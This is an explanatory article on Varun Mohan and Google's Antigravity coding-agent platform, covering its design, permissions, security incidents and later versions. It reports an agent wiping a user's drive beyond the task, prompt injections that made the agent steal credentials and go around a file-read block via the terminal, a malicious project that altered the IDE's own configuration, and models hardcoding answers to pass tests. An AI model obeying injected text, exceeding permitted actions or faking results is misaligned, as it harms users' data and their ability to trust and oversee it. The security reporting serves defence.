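# Varun Mohan at Google DeepMind: Google Antigravity and autonomous coding agents

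## Mohan's move to Google DeepMind and how Antigravity works (July to November 2025)

Varun Mohan is a software engineer who leads Google Antigravity, a platform on which AI agents write, run and test software. In 2021 he and Douglas Chen founded Codeium, a start-up that made AI tools for programmers and changed its name to Windsurf in April 2025. Mohan was its chief executive until July 2025, when he left for Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Google released Antigravity on 18 November 2025.

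Windsurf's main product was an integrated development environment (IDE), the application in which programmers write, run and debug code. Unlike an ordinary IDE, it included a coding agent, an AI model that works on a software task over many steps by reading files, editing code, running commands and checking the results. Autocomplete, the older form of AI help, only suggests the next few words or lines.

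### The Windsurf deal

In May 2025, Windsurf gave OpenAI an exclusive period to buy the company for $3 billion. On 11 July, Allie Garfinkle (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s $3 billion deal with AI coding startup Windsurf collapses* that the period had ended without a sale. Google announced its own arrangement the same day.

Google hired Mohan, Chen and a small group of their staff and paid for a non-exclusive licence to Windsurf's technology, but it did not buy the company or take a stake in it. Windsurf kept the right to use the technology and to license it to others. Reuters reporters Cai, Hu and Lamba put the price at $2.4 billion in *Google hires Windsurf execs in $2.4 billion deal*, citing a person familiar with the arrangement, and described the whole sum as licence fees. Bloomberg Law's *Google Is Said to Pay $2.4 Billion for Windsurf Assets, Talent* (2025) gives about the same amount,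 also from unnamed people, but describes it as a payment for both talent and licensing rights. Google declined to comment on the terms, and no company had confirmed the figure.

Most of the 250 employees stayed at Windsurf, according to Entrepreneur's *Google Swoops in to Make a $2.4 Billion Deal With a Startup*. On 14 July Cognition AI, the start-up behind a coding agent named Devin, agreed to buy Windsurf's product, brand, intellectual property and remaining teams. Kritika Lamba (2025), in *Cognition AI to buy Windsurf, doubling down on AI-driven coding*, reported that Windsurf had recurring revenue of $82 million a year and more than 350 business customers. Google's reported payment was thus about 29 times Windsurf's yearly revenue, but the revenue and customers went to Cognition. Google got a team that had already built a coding agent, and permission to reuse the technology. The Google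 spokesperson who wrote to Garfinkle welcomed "top AI coding talent" to the company's work on agents. In a joint statement, Mohan and Chen said little more than that they were excited to be joining.

### Mohan's role and his colleagues

Mohan was co-lead of Antigravity when it launched in November 2025, and VentureBeat noted his post on X saying that the product came from his team. His title was director of software engineering by May 2026, when he and his colleague Logan Kilpatrick wrote *Building the agentic future* (2026), Google's round-up of announcements for developers. Six months later, Lindsay Schneider introduced him as "Google Antigravity lead" in *How agents are reshaping software engineering* (2026), published on Google's site.

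Two other people from Windsurf help lead Antigravity. Anshul Ramachandran, a founding engineer at Windsurf who had earlier worked on self-driving cars, is a group product manager at Google DeepMind and Antigravity's product lead, according to his Google Cloud speaker page. Kevin Hou leads product engineering. Hou's *Defying Gravity* (2025), a talk at a conference of AI engineers in launch week, is the fullest early account of how the product works. The post that announced Antigravity is signed by the whole team. The talk and the post describe a product that Mohan helped to lead, but neither should be taken as his own words.

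### How a coding agent runs

A language model by itself only turns text into more text. To make it an agent, engineers add a harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions and carries out its actions. The harness sends the model the user's request and a description of the available tools. The model outputs an action to take, such as opening a certain file. The harness opens the file and sends back the contents, and the cycle repeats with further actions until the model signals that the task is done. For many of the actions, the harness runs commands in the terminal, a text window where programmers type commands to install, start and test programs.

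When an agent fails, it is hard to tell from the outside whether the model or the harness is at fault. Hou said his team worked a few dozen feet from the researchers who train Gemini, Google's family of models, to operate a computer screen. Sometimes his team found that the model was weak at something, and the researchers looked for a gap in its training data. At other times the researchers told his team that the harness was "pretty screwed up" and that its tools needed fixing. He presented this exchange of feedback and access to Gemini 3 a couple of months before its release as the main advantages of building the product inside DeepMind.

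Models read and write in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of a word, and the companies that supply models measure and price usage by the token. An agent that reads twenty files and retries a failing test uses far more tokens than one that renames a button. The free preview of Antigravity had usage limits that refreshed every five hours and depended on how much work the agent did, so a user with simple tasks could send many more prompts than a user with hard ones.

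### Editor, Agent Manager and browser

Google released Antigravity for Windows, macOS and Linux on the same day as Gemini 3 Pro, then its newest model. Users could also choose Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 or OpenAI's GPT-OSS. The application had three work surfaces.

The editor is the familiar part of Antigravity. It has autocomplete, short commands that users can give within the code, and a side panel for talking to an agent. On launch day the programmer Simon Willison (2025) wrote in *Google Antigravity* that the product looked at first glance like "yet another VS Code fork", a separately developed copy of Microsoft's widely used code editor, but that on a closer look it was "a fair bit more interesting than that". Hou acknowledged on stage that it was a fork and invited the audience to make memes about it. Developers who searched the application also found references to Cascade, Windsurf's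 agent system, as one would expect if the team had used its licence.

The new part was the Agent Manager, a screen from which a user starts and follows several agents at once, each in its own project or on its own piece of the same project. An inbox collects requests that need a human answer, such as approval for a terminal command, and desktop notifications tell the user when one arrives. The user's permission settings determine which actions an agent may take without asking. The team deliberately kept the editor and the Agent Manager in separate windows, with a keyboard shortcut to switch between them, and in May 2026 Google made them separate applications.

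The third surface is a Chrome browser that the agent controls. The agent can click, scroll and run JavaScript, the programming language of web pages. One of the browser's two uses is research, because much of the knowledge that programmers rely on is outside the code. Hou's examples were Google Docs and the dashboards on which a company tracks its bugs. According to the product's later documentation, the browser keeps a separate profile, which does not share the user's existing sign-ins but remembers any that the user makes inside it. Hou told the audience that it had the same log-ins as the user's normal Chrome, but AI Engineer's written account of the talk, *Defying Gravity* (2025), corrects this. The separate profile limits which accounts an agent could reach if it were misled by prompt injection, which is text hidden in a page or file that the agent wrongly treats as an instruction.

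The agent also uses the browser for testing. Without a browser, an agent can write a web page and check that the code runs, but it can't see the page.

### The four principles

*Introducing Google Antigravity, a New Era in AI-Assisted Software Development* (Google Antigravity Team, 2025) organised the case for the product around four "tenets" of trust, autonomy, feedback and self-improvement. Each corresponds to something in the software, although any company might choose such words.

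On trust, the team complained that existing tools went to one of two extremes. Some showed every action the agent took, which is too much to follow for long. Others showed only the final code change, not how the agent got there or whether it had checked its work. Antigravity's agents instead produce artifacts, which are reviewable products of their work such as plans, task lists, screenshots and browser recordings. Users can still see the individual actions, grouped by task, but are supposed to review the artifacts instead.

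Autonomy meant that one agent could move between editor, terminal and browser without a person carrying results between them. It was also the reason for the Agent Manager. In the older design, an agent runs in a panel of the editor while the programmer waits. The team wanted to make the agent primary, with the editor and browser as tools it uses, so that the programmer could work on something else. Google (2025) suggested on its developer blog that users hand over a whole bug to an agent, which would work in the background to reproduce the fault, write a test that catches it and then write the fix.

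The argument for feedback is the most concrete of the four. Suppose an agent gets 80% of a task right. That ought to be useful, the team wrote, but if the user has no easy way to correct the agent, sorting out the remaining 20% can cost more effort than the agent saved. The team aimed this at agents that run only on a remote server, where a user sends off a request and later gets back a finished result to take or leave. Antigravity runs on the user's own machine and lets the user comment on the work while it is going on. (The 80% is an illustration. Neither the team nor Hou reported a measured completion rate.)

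"Self-improvement" is an overstated name for this feature, which lets agents save notes to a knowledge base and look them up in later tasks. A note may hold useful code or the steps that worked for a particular job. Hou's example was an agent that has to use an unfamiliar web service. Given the documentation and an access key, it sends trial requests until it has worked out the exact form of the replies, then writes a report. Saving the report spares the next agent the same research. Nothing in this description involves retraining the model. The improvement comes from the accumulated notes, and any errors in them would presumably persist too.

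### One feature from request to recording

On stage, Hou used a small web page that shows a different painting each time the user refreshes it. He had asked for a new feature, a small card that opens on the page. The audience saw the end of the job, and the earlier steps follow his general account of how an agent handles a sizable task.

When the user types a request, the model first decides whether the job needs artifacts. Changing a title does not. For a larger job, the agent reads the relevant files and writes an implementation plan, a text document that sets out the intended changes and lists any open questions. The user can first step in at this point, by highlighting a passage and attaching a comment, as in Google Docs. Hou gave the example of a user who wants the page styled in plain CSS, the standard language for the look of web pages, rather than with Tailwind, a popular add-on.

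The model partly determines whether the agent waits for an answer. "If it has no questions, why should it wait?" Hou asked, calling this a bet on the models. The bet's weakness is that an agent that has misunderstood the request without noticing will also have no questions.

Next the agent edits the files, and a task list shows its progress. It then uses the terminal to start the program on the user's own computer. This step may put a request for approval in the inbox. Once the page is running, the agent opens it in the browser and tries the new feature by clicking on it as a visitor would. A blue border shows that the agent is controlling the window. Because Gemini can interpret images, it can see if, for example, the card is in the wrong place, and go back to the code.

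The agent finishes with a walkthrough, which summarizes what it changed and how it checked the change. Hou compared it to the description a programmer writes when asking colleagues to accept new code. In the demonstration, the walkthrough included a recording of the browser, with a blue circle marking the mouse pointer. The user can comment here too, by selecting a region of a screenshot and writing what is wrong with it. The agent takes up these comments without stopping its work. Commenting early is more useful because the agent may have to redo whatever it builds in the meantime.

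### What an artifact proves

Google claims in its tutorial for new users that artifacts "solve the trust gap". According to the tutorial, when an agent said it had fixed a bug, the developer previously had to read the code to check, but in Antigravity the agent produces an artifact "to prove it".

This claim is too strong for most artifacts. An implementation plan shows what the agent meant to do. A completed task list is the agent's own report that it did the work, and the text of a walkthrough is a longer report by the same model. If the model is mistaken about its work, all three will probably contain the mistake.

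Screenshots and recordings are better evidence than the model's written account because they capture what the program did. A recording of the card opening on the painting page shows that it opened on that machine after that click. It doesn't show what happens on a phone or when a painting fails to load, whether the agent left unrelated files alone, or whether the new code is secure and another programmer could maintain it. AI Engineer's account of the talk includes the same reservation, that a recording is evidence of the interactions in it but doesn't guarantee that every behaviour of the application is correct. Someone still has to run wider tests and read the code, and Antigravity shows the user each changed line for that purpose.

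Artifacts do seem well suited to catching an agent that has misunderstood the request. A user who wanted the card on the left will see at once that it is on the right, and a plan that names the wrong add-on takes seconds to correct. Such misunderstandings are common. Hidden defects are harder to spot, and a convincing recording could make a busy user less inclined to look for them.

The models also had to learn to produce artifacts properly. Hou, who gave no measurements, said that the early versions were not good because little in a model's training data resembles this kind of review, and that his team worked with the researchers until Gemini 3 Pro handled artifacts well.

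### The limit the team set at launch

The Antigravity Team was fairly careful in its launch post about how much an agent could do alone. It wrote that models such as Gemini 3 had begun to run for longer periods without intervention across several surfaces, but "not yet for days at a time". It did not specify how long these runs lasted or how often they succeeded. Hou also acknowledged that users might not yet trust the agent with some tasks, and he described the editor as an "escape hatch" for those tasks.

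The Agent Manager, a screen for supervising many agents, is useful when each agent can work for a long time without help. In November 2025, by the team's account, that ability was only starting to appear. Hou said they were building for the future and expected users to move from the editor to the Agent Manager as models improved. In launch week, the more immediate problem was a shortage of computing capacity. Willison's first session went well enough until it stopped with an error about an overloaded model, and Hou apologised on stage for running out of capacity.

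## Mohan's case for autonomous agents and the problems users met (November 2025 to March 2026)

A week after Google released Antigravity, Mohan made the case for it in an interview with Logan Kilpatrick on *Release Notes*, a Google podcast about its AI products. Sandbox Labs AI's *Weightless Architect* (2025), an admiring blog post about the interview, quotes him on why he thought coding tools had to do more than write code.

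### The ceiling on faster coding

In that account, Mohan imagines a developer with "a hundred units of time". If tools only make it easy to write code, he says, "there's a limit to how much more we can accelerate software". The developer still has to find out what is wrong, read about unfamiliar services and test whether the program works.

Suppose a project takes 100 hours, 40 of which are spent writing code. A tool that doubles coding speed saves 20 hours, making the whole project 1.25 times as fast. A tool that makes coding instant still leaves the other 60 hours, so the project can be at most 100/60, or about 1.67, times as fast unless the tool also shortens the other work. In general, if coding is a fraction *p* of the work and a tool makes it *s* times as fast, the whole project speeds up by a factor of 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*), which can never exceed 1 / (1 − *p*). Computer engineers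 call this Amdahl's law.

The argument explains why Antigravity's agents have a browser. The episode's chapter list includes "Beyond writing code" and a chapter on using the browser for research and testing. If agents made coding instant and also halved the other 60 hours, the project would take 30 hours, a 3.33-fold speed-up.

Time spent supervising agents reduces the speed-up. If instant coding adds 15 hours of checking to the 60 hours that remain, the project takes 75 hours and the speed-up falls to 1.33. The value of an autonomous agent therefore depends heavily on how much checking it needs, and Mohan gives no measurement of that in Sandbox Labs AI's account.

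Mohan described starting several agents at once, for example one to fix a bug, one to research baseball statistics and one to analyse some metrics. He then, in the blog's words, "grabs a coffee". Running agents in parallel saves waiting time but still leaves one person with three results to judge. The method works best when the results are quick to check, or when the user is willing to accept them unchecked.

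In the blog's paraphrase, Mohan said the ideal user directs agents rather than typing code. The person chooses the tasks and judges the results, and the agents do most of the work in between. Mohan also said that Google co-founder Sergey Brin was "shipping a lot of CLs and PRs" (code changes submitted for review) with Antigravity. That is evidence that people inside Google used the tool on real work, but not of how good the changes were.

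Mohan ended with his largest hope: "We'd like singular developers to build entire companies." His own argument suggests that this is a distant hope. Software is only part of a company's work, just as coding is only part of a developer's, so a person who could build any program in an afternoon would still have to find customers and answer their complaints.

### What an agent could do without asking

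A user can only leave the agent to work alone if the permission settings let it continue without asking at every step. Google's *Agent Modes / Settings* describes the main options, and two security companies that tested the product in launch week, PromptArmor and Mindgard, recorded the defaults.

| Setting | Choices | Default at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Review of plans | Always Proceed (never wait for the user); Agent Decides; Request Review (always wait) | Agent Decides |
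| Terminal commands | Off (ask, except for commands on an allow list); Auto (the agent decides whether to ask); Turbo (never ask, except for commands on a deny list) | Auto |
| Files outside the project folder | Allow or forbid the agent to view and edit them | Forbid |

Users could switch the agent's browser access on or off and keep a list of permitted web addresses. A video review transcribed on FindTube also describes three settings for running JavaScript on web pages: disable it, ask first or go ahead.

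The allow and deny lists match commands by their text. On Mac and Linux, an entry matches any command that begins with the same words, so a user who allows "git status" also allows "git status --short" but not "git push". A deny list therefore stops only the commands the user anticipated.

New users could skip these choices by picking a ready-made mode when they first launched Antigravity. In the recommended mode, "Agent-assisted development", the model decided whether its plan needed review and whether a command needed approval. Hou was therefore relying on the models' judgment for commands as well as plans, and a command wrongly run without approval can do damage immediately.

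### A wiped drive

In late November 2025 a photographer and graphic designer in Greece, whom the press identified only as Tassos M, was using Antigravity to build a small program to sort his pictures by rating. He had chosen Turbo, according to TechRadar's *Google’s Antigravity AI deleted a developer’s drive and then apologized*. To restart a server, he first had to delete its cache, a store of temporary files, and he asked the agent to do it.

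The agent ran a delete command on his entire D: drive instead of the project folder. PiunikaWeb (2025) reported that the command bypassed the recycle bin. According to Windows Central, when he asked whether he had ever given permission for this, the agent apologised and suggested recovery software.

The evidence for all this is the user's Reddit post and video. The Register's *Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence* (2025) brought the story to a wider audience, and he gave that outlet his name on condition that it not print it in full. Nobody appears to have examined the machine independently. OECD's *Google Antigravity AI Deletes User's Entire Hard Drive* (2025), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, adds little confirmation because software wrote its summary. It also describes the agent as "bypassing safeguards", which is misleading if he was in Turbo,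 because he would already have switched off the safeguard that mattered, the request for approval.

Even so, the loss was not simply his fault. He had let the agent run commands without asking and told it to clear a cache, but he had not agreed to lose a drive. Turbo gave permission for terminal commands as a class, whatever they might destroy. Antigravity's artifacts, such as screenshots and walkthroughs, would not have prevented the loss because they come after the damage. An approval prompt might have, but only if he, as a photographer, could see from the text of the command that it pointed at the wrong place.

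### Hidden instructions and untrusted projects

The drive incident was an accident, but security researchers were more worried about people deliberately misleading an agent. They began publishing their findings within days of the launch.

PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* describes a prompt injection attack. The researchers accepted the recommended settings and asked the agent to follow an integration guide from the web, in which they had hidden instructions in tiny print. Following those instructions, the agent collected passwords and pieces of private code from the project. It then started a subagent, a second agent that does part of the first one's task, to open a web address that carried the data to the attacker. This attack worked only if the user had switched on the browser tools, but PromptArmor found three other ways to steal data without them.

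Two protections failed. A default setting blocked the agent's file-reading tool from opening the file that held the passwords, but the agent read the file through the terminal instead. The list of permitted web addresses did not stop the subagent because Antigravity's default list included a public service that records visits for anyone who signs up.

PromptArmor expected users to miss such an attack. Users could watch each agent's log and step in, but the Agent Manager is designed so that they don't have to. The user Mohan imagined, who gets coffee while the agents work, would not be reading the log.

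Google did not dispute the general risk. It warned users about data theft when they first opened Antigravity, so PromptArmor published the flaw without first reporting it privately. Willison (2025) pointed out that Google listed such flaws as "known issues" it was working to fix. In that list, Google wrote that the agent was cautious with sensitive files but that "there's no enforcement". According to Analytics Insight's *Google’s Antigravity Faces Security Warnings Within 24 Hours of Launch*, the company invited outside researchers to report more bugs and promised public updates as fixes came out.

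Mindgard's *Forced Descent* (2025) describes a flaw that was harder to put in that category. Programmers often download other people's projects, which can include rules for the agent to follow. Mindgard found that a malicious project could use its rules to make the agent change Antigravity's own configuration, so that the attacker's code ran each time the application started. The code kept running after the user closed the project, and even after the user removed and reinstalled Antigravity.

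The researchers then tried the strictest settings available. They set terminal commands to Off and plan review to Request Review, and they blocked access to files outside the project. The attack still worked, and Antigravity never asked for approval. Antigravity did ask users whether they trusted a project when they first opened it, but if they answered no, the agent never finished loading, so they had to say yes to use the product.

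Mindgard reported the flaw on 19 November, the day after the launch. Two days later Google closed the report as "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)", saying it already knew about the problem. It reopened the report the same day after Mindgard objected. Mindgard published its findings on 25 November. Google then passed the report to the product team to decide whether a fix was needed, adding that the flaw did not seem severe enough to earn a reward. Mindgard had reported no fix when it last updated its account on 8 December.

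The security researcher Johann Rehberger reported flaws to Windsurf in May 2025, when Mohan was its chief executive, and later found that Antigravity still had them. His write-up for Embrace The Red, *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE*, covers five vulnerabilities, including some that allow data theft and remote command execution. The licence that let Mohan's team start from a working coding agent seems to have brought some known flaws with it, though the write-up doesn't show what Mohan knew of the reports.

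PromptArmor and Mindgard both sell AI security, so they had a commercial reason to make the problems sound alarming. But they published the steps of their tests, and Google acknowledged the two main dangers, stolen data and unwanted commands, in its own list. Both companies demonstrated what an attacker could do, and neither reported an attack on a real user.

### The sandbox and the settings in late 2026

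A sandbox is a more dependable protection than the model's judgement. It is a restricted environment in which the operating system itself blocks commands from reaching certain files or the network. Google added one for terminal commands after the launch, but it was off by default and at first worked only on macOS, according to the documentation quoted in *Antigravity's new Terminal Sandboxing is here*. The first version would therefore not have saved a Windows user's D: drive. DeepakNess, the blogger who wrote that post, initially welcomed the sandbox because he could let the agent work freely inside one folder, but he switched it off after it kept asking him to run the same repair command.

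Google also introduced Strict Mode, which limits network access, prevents the agent from writing outside the project and runs all commands in the sandbox. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Dan Lisichkin of Pillar Security had found a way to run an attacker's code through Antigravity's file-search tool, which did not properly check the text it received. The search ran before Strict Mode's restrictions applied, so they did not stop the attack. According to CyberScoop, Pillar reported the bug on 6 January 2026, and Google patched it on 28 February and paid a bounty. That was a better response than the one Mindgard first received, although it took 53 days.

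The settings became more fine-grained over the following months. In June, a user called Erick_Joseph complained on Google's forum, in *Ah, did you change how the AI responds to security verifications?*, that the new checks got in the way of testing his own code. Support staff replied that Strict Mode now made the agent stop and ask before it touched certain sensitive folders.

By November 2026 each project had its own permissions. Google's tutorial describes a security preset that lets users require review of every terminal command and file access, along with separate rules for folders, web addresses and outside tools. The agent asks before it starts a browser session. For plan review, the agent now writes an implementation plan when the user types a command for one. Releasebot's *Antigravity Updates & Release Notes* (2026) also lists a permissions picker beside the message box, added on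 12 October, and a request for approval before the browser agent downloads a file, added on 9 November.

Two weaker sources add some details. A machine-written wiki page from August 2026 describes rules that deny, ask or allow, in that order of priority, and says that a project's own files cannot grant permissions. If that is right, a downloaded project can no longer approve its own actions, although it can still contain instructions meant to mislead the agent. *Antigravity CLI docs, condensed*, an unofficial digest of the manual for the command-line version, says the sandbox is off by default there too. Cautious users therefore had much better tools than at launch, but at least in that version they still had to turn on the strongest one, the sandbox.

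### Quotas that ran out for days

Most users never faced an attack, and running out of quota was a more common problem. The overloads during launch week were perhaps to be expected of a free preview, but by early 2026 paying users were complaining on Google's forum that they could not use Antigravity.

Their main complaint was how long their quotas took to refresh. Subscribers to the AI Pro plan understood that their quota would renew every five hours. One found that after he renewed his subscription, the wait had grown to five or six days. Another wrote that the application showed his quota as fully available, accepted one small request and then locked him out for 140 hours. He tried a friend's account and got the same result. In March 2026 a third user reported a wait of 124 hours and 41 minutes.

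A support forum attracts people with problems, so these posts can't show how common the lockouts were. But they consistently describe a promised wait of hours that turned into most of a week. One subscriber suspected an unannounced weekly cap, while others thought it was a bug. Whatever the cause, running out of quota disrupts someone who builds a working day around several agents much more than someone who only uses autocomplete.

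### The February 2026 account shutdowns

In February 2026 Google abruptly cut off a group of users, many of them paying customers. They had been running OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent created by Peter Steinberger, on Google's models. They signed in with their Antigravity accounts and let OpenClaw use the resulting access token, which allows one program to use another service in the user's name. OpenClaw could then use the computing capacity that Google had set aside for Antigravity.

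Mohan defended the decision on X. VentureBeat quotes him as saying there had been "a massive increase in malicious usage of the Antigravity backend", which had "tremendously degraded the quality of service for our users". He wrote that Google had needed a quick way to shut off access.

The explanation is plausible, because agents that run all day use far more tokens than a person typing requests, and Antigravity was visibly short of capacity. But Mohan gave no figures in the quoted remarks, so outsiders could not tell how much of the strain came from OpenClaw. VentureBeat noted that Google may also have had a competitive motive, since the shutdown stopped Gemini from being used by a tool that OpenAI, Google's main rival, was by then backing.

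Users objected mainly to how Google enforced the rule. Business Today (2026) quotes Steinberger calling the move "pretty draconian" and saying that he would probably remove support for Antigravity. He said Anthropic contacted him politely when it had a problem, whereas "Google just... bans?" Wilson0910 wrote on Google's forum, in *Antigravity service disabled*, that he paid $249.99 a month for the AI Ultra plan and had not known that OpenClaw broke the terms of service. He said he had stopped using it immediately, and he asked for his access back. "Malicious" is too harsh a description of a customer like him, even if his use did add to the load.

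The extent of the bans was also disputed. Mohan said Google had blocked these people only from Antigravity and had not closed their Google accounts, which for many would mean losing their email and files as well. DeepakNess, in *Google bans users for using Antigravity with OpenClaw*, found that most complaints fitted this description but one post contradicted it. OECD's *Google Restricts and Suspends AI Ultra and Antigravity Users* (2026) also mentions disruption to wider Google accounts "in some cases". Neither source documents such a case in enough detail to settle the matter.

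Google then reversed the bans. Its staff told Wilson0910 that they had heard the complaints and were rolling out "a system-wide automated unban for all affected accounts". Users in another thread, *I think I was using it to call up the ai model*, received the same message after writing to the support addresses and getting no answer. After the reversal, a subscriber paying €144.99 a month complained on the forum that Google's system kept locking him out because he moved between four computers. He said that he had never used OpenClaw, and that the system had blocked him again after a human engineer restored his access earlier that month.

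## Antigravity 2.0 and the operating system built by agents (April to June 2026)

In April 2026, Mohan and his colleague Kevin Hou appeared on *Builders*, a podcast from the venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins. Mohan advised listeners to treat anything they build around a model as "a massively depreciating asset", although his own team builds a harness. Kleiner Perkins' *Google DeepMind’s Vision for Agent-First Development* (2026) quotes the remark.

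### An asset that loses its value

Mohan's test was whether the model would soon be able to do the job itself. Anyone who bets that it won't, he said, is "probably on the wrong side of the equation". For example, a team might spend three months building software that summarises old files for a model that loses track of large projects. If the next model can take in the whole project at once, that work is wasted, and the summaries may do harm because they leave things out.

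He also said that "there is a maximum size of the team", and that productivity gains from AI have to outpace headcount. The published remarks don't include a number. A limit on team size fits with the idea that code will soon be out of date, since a large team writes more of it, but this connection is an inference.

In the same episode, Hou gave similar engineering advice, warning against overbuilding and against rigid structures around the model. He was harsher on programmers, telling developers that "if you're typing, you will get left behind".

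Google was meanwhile putting more into its harness. In Sequoia Capital's *Google DeepMind's Logan Kilpatrick*, a podcast interview recorded just after Google's developer conference in May, Kilpatrick predicted that within 12 months models would have "digested" much of what harnesses do. He also described Antigravity's harness as the new link between Google's products, including Search, the Gemini app and its cloud services. According to Google's *Catch up on 12 major I/O 2026 moments* (2026), Search would use Antigravity to build custom page layouts and small tools for users.

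These positions are compatible, because a harness that loses value can still be worth building if it is useful enough before it becomes obsolete. Kilpatrick said it is very hard to train a good model for long coding jobs without a product in which people do such jobs, and he gave this as the reason for the Windsurf deal. If he is right, the model can keep the benefits of training on that kind of work even after the harness code goes out of date.

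Mohan's argument also applies better to some parts of a harness than to others. A smarter model may not need summaries or step-by-step instructions, but permission settings and sandboxes exist for when the model is wrong, as it was when the D: drive was wiped.

### Antigravity without the IDE

Google released Antigravity 2.0 on 19 May 2026 at I/O, its yearly developer conference. The original product was an IDE with the Agent Manager attached. Version 2.0 is a separate desktop application, without an IDE, in which the user talks to agents and comments on their artifacts. Google DeepMind's *Introducing Google Antigravity 2.0* gives two main reasons for the change. Speeding up only the coding can only help so much, as Mohan had argued in November, and people were already using the Agent Manager for work other than programming, for which an IDE is confusing.

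Google offered the same harness in three other forms:

- **A command-line tool, Antigravity CLI**, runs the agents from the terminal. Google's announcement, reproduced by gihyo.jp (2026), promised "the exact same harness and same models".
- **A software development kit** lets programmers define their own agents and run them on their own servers.
- **Hosted agents** run on Google's servers. One request from a customer's program starts an agent in an isolated Linux environment, and later requests can resume with its files intact. Google's *Gemini API Managed Agents* describes later additions, including a choice of models and free access.

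New commands let users decide how independent an agent should be. With "/goal", the agent approved its own plan and asked no questions until it judged the task finished. With "/grill-me", it questioned the user about the details before it started. Users could also schedule agents to run at set times and write "hooks", scripts that ran at fixed points in the agent's work and could block an action. Google (2026) extended the terminal sandbox to other operating systems and added masking of passwords and other credentials.

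Antigravity 2.0 went against the product's general direction in one respect, by no longer letting the agent decide when to open the browser. In the original product, the agent chose badly often enough to get in people's way, so in 2.0 it uses the browser only when the user types "/browser". The team said this was the right design for now, until it had better evidence of the agent's judgement. The change came a month after Mohan advised betting on the model.

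### How a main agent divides the work

The first version of Antigravity had one specialised subagent, which operated the browser. In 2.0 the main agent can create others as it needs them. Aha! Mind's *Subagents, Hooks, Scheduled Tasks, Agent Management, Voice, and Much More*, a repost of Google's guide to the new features, describes three kinds: subagents with built-in roles, copies of the main agent, and subagents whose goal the main agent writes for the task at hand. A subagent has the same tools and permissions as the main agent, and it can run in the background while the user keeps talking to the main agent.

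Two agents that edit the same file at once can overwrite each other's work. So when subagents need to work separately, Antigravity gives each its own Git worktree, an extra working copy of the project in its own folder. Git is the standard program for tracking versions of code. A person or an agent still has to combine the copies afterwards. If one subagent has renamed a function that another's new code calls, the combined code may fail even if each copy works on its own.

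Users disagreed about whether subagents save tokens. *One prompt, four (sub)agents, and ninety seconds to get a working app* (2026), a programmer's account of a small test, lists lower token use among the benefits because no agent has to process the context of every task. It also describes a "tax", the effort of assigning and reviewing several agents' work. In *Has google never heard of the "lossy delegation" problem?*, a user on Google's forum argued that subagents waste tokens on summaries of material the main agent could have read directly, and that the result is worse.

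Both can be right. A model keeps no memory between requests, so the harness normally resends the whole conversation each time. If a job takes 100 requests and each adds 1,000 tokens to the conversation, a single agent processes 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100), or about 5 million tokens. Four subagents making 25 requests each process about 1.3 million in total. But the saving shrinks with every extra request a subagent makes to find information another agent already had, and it can disappear if a summary omits a detail and the work has to be redone. Splitting therefore suits jobs whose parts are mostly independent.

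### Seven roles in an agent team

For much larger jobs, Google added the "/teamwork-preview" command, which starts a team of agents with fixed roles. Google (2026) explained the design in *Google Antigravity Built an OS (and more)*, a post signed by the Antigravity team.

The user's request goes to an agent called the Sentinel, which organizes it and starts an Orchestrator. The Orchestrator divides the job into milestones and assigns them, but never writes code. For each milestone, an Explorer studies the requirements and earlier logs and proposes a strategy. A Worker writes the code and runs the tests. A Reviewer then examines the changes for design flaws, and a Critic tries to break the program with difficult tests. Finally, an Auditor looks for faked results.

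The team needed the Auditor because a model that can't solve a problem will sometimes write code that only appears to. If a test expects the answer 42, the code may just return 42. The Auditor checks the code for such tricks separately from the tests, and the Sentinel can't report success to the user until after a final audit. This improves on a walkthrough written by the agent that did the work. But the team in Google's demonstration ran on one model, so its Reviewers and Auditors may well have missed the same things as its Workers.

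Two other mechanisms keep a long job running. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so after starting a certain number of subagents, the Orchestrator writes the state of the project to files, starts a successor and shuts down. A timed check looks at the progress files that subagents update. If a file has not changed for too long, the Sentinel stops its subagent and starts a replacement.

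All this is an elaborate harness, with instructions that came to "many thousands of lines". A manager that is not allowed to write code looks like the sort of rigid structure Hou had warned against a month earlier. The team asked whether smarter models would force it to rethink the whole arrangement.

### An operating system in 12 hours

At I/O, Mohan presented the team's most ambitious test, in which Antigravity's agents had built the core of an operating system from an empty project in about 12 hours. An operating system is the software that lets programs share a computer's processor, memory, files and devices. The job used 93 subagents, more than 15,000 model requests and 2.6 billion tokens, and cost under $1,000.

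He then ran Doom, a 1993 shooting game that programmers have long used to show off unusual machines. The system still lacked a keyboard driver, the code that passes key presses to a program, so agents wrote one on stage and the game ran. *Google Antigravity 2.0 Launches at I/O 2026 With Desktop App and CLI* (2026) calls this the headline moment of the launch. Doom is a reasonable test of the basics, because memory, files, graphics and keyboard all have to work together, but it doesn't test whether the system is secure or can run for a month without crashing.

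The Antigravity team's written account gives exact figures of 15,314 model calls and $916.92 at Google's prices for developers. The agents used Gemini 3.5 Flash, a fast, relatively cheap model that Google released the same day. The older Gemini 3.1 Pro could not do the job, which supports Mohan's view that much depends on the model. The team did not report a test of 3.5 Flash without the seven roles, which would have helped show how much the harness contributed.

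The written account also lists the keyboard driver as part of the original task and says the finished system needed no human corrections. It doesn't mention that a driver was missing on stage. Mohan may have used a different build.

### Paying to read the same text again

The rounded figures given on stage work out to averages of about 173,000 tokens per request, 161 requests per subagent and at most $0.38 per million tokens. The exact request count and cost give about 170,000 tokens per request, 165 requests per subagent and $0.35 per million tokens. The agents averaged about 21 requests a minute over 12 hours.

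A text of 170,000 tokens is as long as a substantial novel. No agent needs that much new information to choose its next edit, so most of it must be context that the harness sent repeatedly. Google's breakdown supports this. Ordinary input was 339 million tokens, about 13% of the total, or 22,000 per request. The other 87% was the model's output, its internal reasoning and "cache reads", which are passages the servers had already processed for an earlier request and could reuse at a discount. Google did not separate the three, but a model rarely writes more than a few thousand tokens before its next action, so cache reads probably account for most of that 87%.

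The discount helps explain why 2.6 billion tokens cost so little. The token total is also a poor guide to the size of the operating system, because an agent that reads one file a hundred times uses far more tokens than one that writes a new file.

### What outsiders could not check

The team acknowledged some of the system's limits. The code was not as good as experienced developers would write, and the system had no support for floating-point arithmetic (calculation with decimal fractions), hardware acceleration, sandboxing and other features people expect of a modern operating system.

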